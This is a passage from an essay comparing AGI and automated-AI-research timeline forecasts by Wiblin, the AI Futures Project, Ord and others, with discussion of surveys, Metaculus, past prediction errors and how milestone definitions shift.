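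The choice between 20% and 5% depends partly on whether training models on checkable work also makes them better at other work. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describes discouraging results from 2025 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026). Training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for, so people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would do the same. The models became much better at mathematics, logic and code, but not at booking a flight or organizing an event. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their own timeline.

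### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the dates hardly changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

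Their main reason was METR's report on the faster pace of research at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. This is evidence about the overall pace of research, but only indirectly about judgement, since Anthropic's researchers were still there to choose the problems.

Lifland and colleagues describe the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without any AI. AI researchers with mediocre taste might meet this definition, because a company could run a million of them at high speed. The project's December 2025 model was stricter and required taste as good as the top human researcher's.

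They also give a 35–65% chance that a more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, will arrive before 2028. This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls "AGI". Top experts in most fields decide what is worth working on, so b is close to zero for this milestone. Anyone who gives it a 50% chance before 2028 must think models are at least 50% likely to match top experts' judgement by then.

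The AI Futures Project's August update cites some direct evidence about research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland responded by raising one parameter, the rate at which AI research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo was already using 3. According to the project, this parameter is the largest source of difference between their forecasts for the period after AI takes over coding.

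But Opus 5 also scored close to chance when Baig and colleagues tested whether it preferred the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. The taste needed to improve AI may be mostly the kind that a program can check, in which case P-Zero's result is more useful than theirs. But if AI research also depends on questions that nobody can score quickly, the parameter is probably too high.

Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, who relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, is more sceptical. METR's report covers Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so the disagreement may come partly from looking at different companies.

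### Wiblin's four disagreements

Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence again in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026). He forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated. He would be shocked if this happened in 2026, finds 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible if trends continue, and sees a real chance of slower progress lasting until the mid-2030s. Overall, his timeline had shortened by about a year.

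The only evidence that pushed him the other way was AI's poor performance at messy work. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many new cafés run by people fail too.

Wiblin identifies four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who think it is 15 to 25 years away. They fit the formula well:

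- How good does AI have to be to automate AI research? If it needs the insight of a superstar researcher, b is low. If it can get by on being adequate, numerous and fast, b is much higher.
- Do models lack crucial abilities that current methods can hardly teach? Wiblin's candidates include learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and having original insights. The more of these AGI needs, the lower p is.
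- Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improve work that nobody can check? If it does so strongly, p is high. Wiblin thinks outsiders still know very little about this, because AI companies have not published what they know.
- Would automating AI research speed it up much? If a shortage of chips held the gain to a factor of two, a would be lower, however good the models' judgement was.

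The last question explains why someone can be optimistic about judgement and still expect AGI fairly late.

### Ord's reasons for a later date

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave 2038 as his median date for the arrival of transformative AI. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that make science and technology advance twice as fast as before.

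One of Ord's reasons is that he doubts AI can tell which questions to ask. In mathematics, for example, there are infinitely many true statements, and almost none are interesting. He also says AI has not shown that it can invent theories that make new questions possible. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord doesn't claim that AI will never invent such theories. He thinks a lot depends on whether AI research advances mainly through small improvements, which current models may manage, or needs rare new ideas.

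He gave the interview before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof weakens doubts about whether AI can solve the hardest problems, but it only slightly weakens this particular reason, because a person chose the problem and mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains new theory.

Ord also thinks some judgement takes calendar time to acquire. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. A new journalist learns to weigh a newspaper's reputation against a story partly by living through controversies. Copies of a system can pool their experience, but they can't experience events that haven't happened yet. Ord guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This would delay AGI under definitions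 that include senior jobs, even if p were 100%.

### Sceptics, surveys and platforms

Some people are sceptical mainly because they think p is low. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. But he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is trying to build such machines, so he presumably thinks b is well above zero. Melanie Mitchell's argument that AI cannot reliably handle situations outside its training also suggests a low p, but does not imply a particular date.

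In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and probably will not arrive this decade. He cites Kokotajlo as having come to agree with the second prediction. Kokotajlo has since returned to much earlier dates, but it is too soon to know whether Marcus is right.

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2025, 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). This is good evidence that short timelines based on scaling alone were a minority view among researchers. The remaining 24% is a share of researchers, not an estimate of p. The question was also about scaling, not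 dates. Wiblin points out that AI companies have repeatedly changed what they scale, from pretraining to training on human feedback to reasoning. A researcher could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still expect the next change to lead to AGI by 2035.

The medians that Aguilera Briones cites, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The 69-year gap is odd, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Perhaps respondents thought of an occupation as including deciding what to do and taking responsibility for it, and of a task as work that somebody had already defined. They may also just answer such questions inconsistently. Either way, changing one word made a far bigger difference than halving p did in the example above.

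On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the predicted date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to Wiblin. But over a five-year period, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5, as Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI on Metaculus, a single system has to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. None of this requires deciding what is worth doing, so people who disagree about whether general intelligence requires that judgement could still agree on the Metaculus date.

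| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Zvi | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research and development | 2028 plausible, mid-2030s possible | July 2026 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
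| Metaculus | One system that passes four set tests | November 2033 | January 2026 |
| AI researchers | Every task / every occupation | Medians 2047 / 2116 | October 2023 |

### How past predictions turned out

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a 60-year-old question in algebra, in 1996, but AI began to solve very famous problems only in 2026. Computers eventually did both things Simon predicted, but decades later than he expected. People who are confident that AI will acquire judgement could easily make the same mistake of underestimating how long it will take.

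Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite kind of mistake. In 1965 he wrote that chess programs could not play even at amateur level, and two years later he lost to one. He later said that he had only been describing the programs of the day. But he also argued that good players focus on the promising part of the board without examining the alternatives one by one, and that a program that has to examine them will have too many possibilities to get through. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and won anyway. Twenty years later AlphaZero, which had learned which moves deserved attention, played even better while examining far fewer positions.

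Dreyfus may well have been right about people, but his argument failed as a forecast because machines could play chess without the ability that people use for it. In the formula, this means that b was higher than he thought. Chess is an easy case, though, because its rules are fixed and a program can check who has won.

The same thing seems to have happened on a smaller scale in late 2025. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the obstacles that experts had named, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. Wiblin attributes the agents' improvement to models becoming less likely to fail at each step of a long task. Raising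 a model's success rate at each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from 8% to 61%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful without supplying any missing ability.

Karpathy's change of mind is strong evidence against confident ten-year estimates for coding agents. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because in coding a person usually supplies the goal and a program can test the result. The AI-run café lost money even though it opened after these agents appeared.

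Optimists have made mistakes recently too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but the forecast was too fast. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given the trends behind this estimate only about a 4% chance, so the project has recently erred in both directions.

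Nothing a machine does could refute Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 verdict that no approach then proposed would produce genuine intelligence, or John Searle's Chinese room argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't count against either one, and the fact that neither has been refuted doesn't support longer timelines. John Haugeland's prediction about machines and ordinary stories was testable and failed, so it does count against the sceptics.

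This record gives some reason to raise b, since machines have several times succeeded without an ability that seemed essential. But the examples are mostly tasks with quick feedback or plenty of human text to learn from. Machines have hardly any record yet of choosing a research programme or running a company for years.

### When the definition moves

A forecast can seem to have moved when the dates being compared are for different milestones. In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back from 2027 to 2034, but 2027 was the date for fully autonomous coding and 2034 the date for superintelligence, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article from January 2026. The new date for autonomous coding was the early 2030s. A reader who saw only the headline would think the forecast had slipped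 by seven years, and would not know that Kokotajlo had shortened it again by April.

Definitions explain less of the gap between Lifland's 2027 and Ord's 2038. Ord's milestone is more demanding, but Lifland and colleagues think AI that beats top experts at nearly everything could well arrive before 2028, so they would presumably expect Ord's milestone soon afterwards. Using Ord's definition might move Lifland's date by a year or two. Most of the remaining difference is a disagreement about how much AI can speed up its own development, although Ord also gave his date before METR published its report.

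As AI improves, it gets harder to say what counts as AGI. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see where the cloud begins, but once they are in the mist they can't say when they entered it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, says in Antena 3's article that the term "AGI" made sense when AI could only play games like chess or Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general.

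A precise definition of general AI does not necessarily help forecasters. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers defining it as AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. A forecaster would have to estimate how hard the last 1% is, and some of those jobs might stay with people for legal or personal reasons. Whether AI needs judgement to qualify can also depend on the threshold. Suppose 5% of remote jobs consist mainly of deciding what other people should work on. AI without that ability could meet a 90% threshold but not a 99% one, so two forecasters with identical expectations could give dates decades apart if they used different thresholds.

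Some forecasters avoid this question by predicting separate abilities. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and would take a person years or even decades. Someone who thinks AI will never choose a good research problem could accept this prediction without changing their mind about AGI.
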